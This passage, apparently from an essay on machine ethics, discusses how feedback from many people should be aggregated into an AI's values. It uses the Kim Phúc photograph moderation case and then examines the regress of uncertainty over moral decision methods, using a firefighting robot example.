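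None of these decisions is neutral. Phan Thi Kim Phúc, the child in the photograph, is still alive, and a rule that treats all voters alike would give her no more say than any other user of the site. Some people would call that fair and others outrageous. Baum and Slavkovik doubt that a voting rule should always ignore who the voters are. They also cite Amartya Sen's principle that some matters are for the individual to decide. Someone who objects to nudity could have their own phone block such pictures, whatever the majority thinks, but this wouldn't protect Kim Phúc from having other people see the photograph.

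Baum and Slavkovik take a position fairly close to that of Conitzer and colleagues, although they present it as a disagreement. Conitzer and colleagues also ask who should give feedback, in what form, and how to combine it, and they note that small children and animals may need someone to represent them. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting, but they want designers to state the moral assumptions behind a procedure and leave them open to challenge. This matters most when a company trains a model on thousands of comparisons, because the rule for combining them may be one that nobody consciously chose.

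### Uncertainty about the method

Credences, normalisation and voting rules are value assumptions too. A builder who is unsure about them might assign credences to the methods as well as to the theories.

In the original firefighting case, the right-hand room is better by about 89 points under expected choiceworthiness, and the left-hand room is better by 1 under the median. If the builder has a credence of 0.5 in each method and weights each gap by its credence, the right-hand room wins easily. It would still win if the credence in expected choiceworthiness were only 0.02, so the problem of fanaticism returns, now among methods rather than theories. If the builder normalises the gaps first, the two methods tie with equal credences. Choosing between raw and normalised gaps would take a further set of credences and another rule for combining them.

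The regress doesn't matter where every method gives the same answer. In the cake-or-death model, after someone has sanctioned a death, all three of HERA's principles and expected value favour baking. The methods disagree about the firefighting robot, so its builder has to settle on one at some point without a higher-level calculation to justify it.
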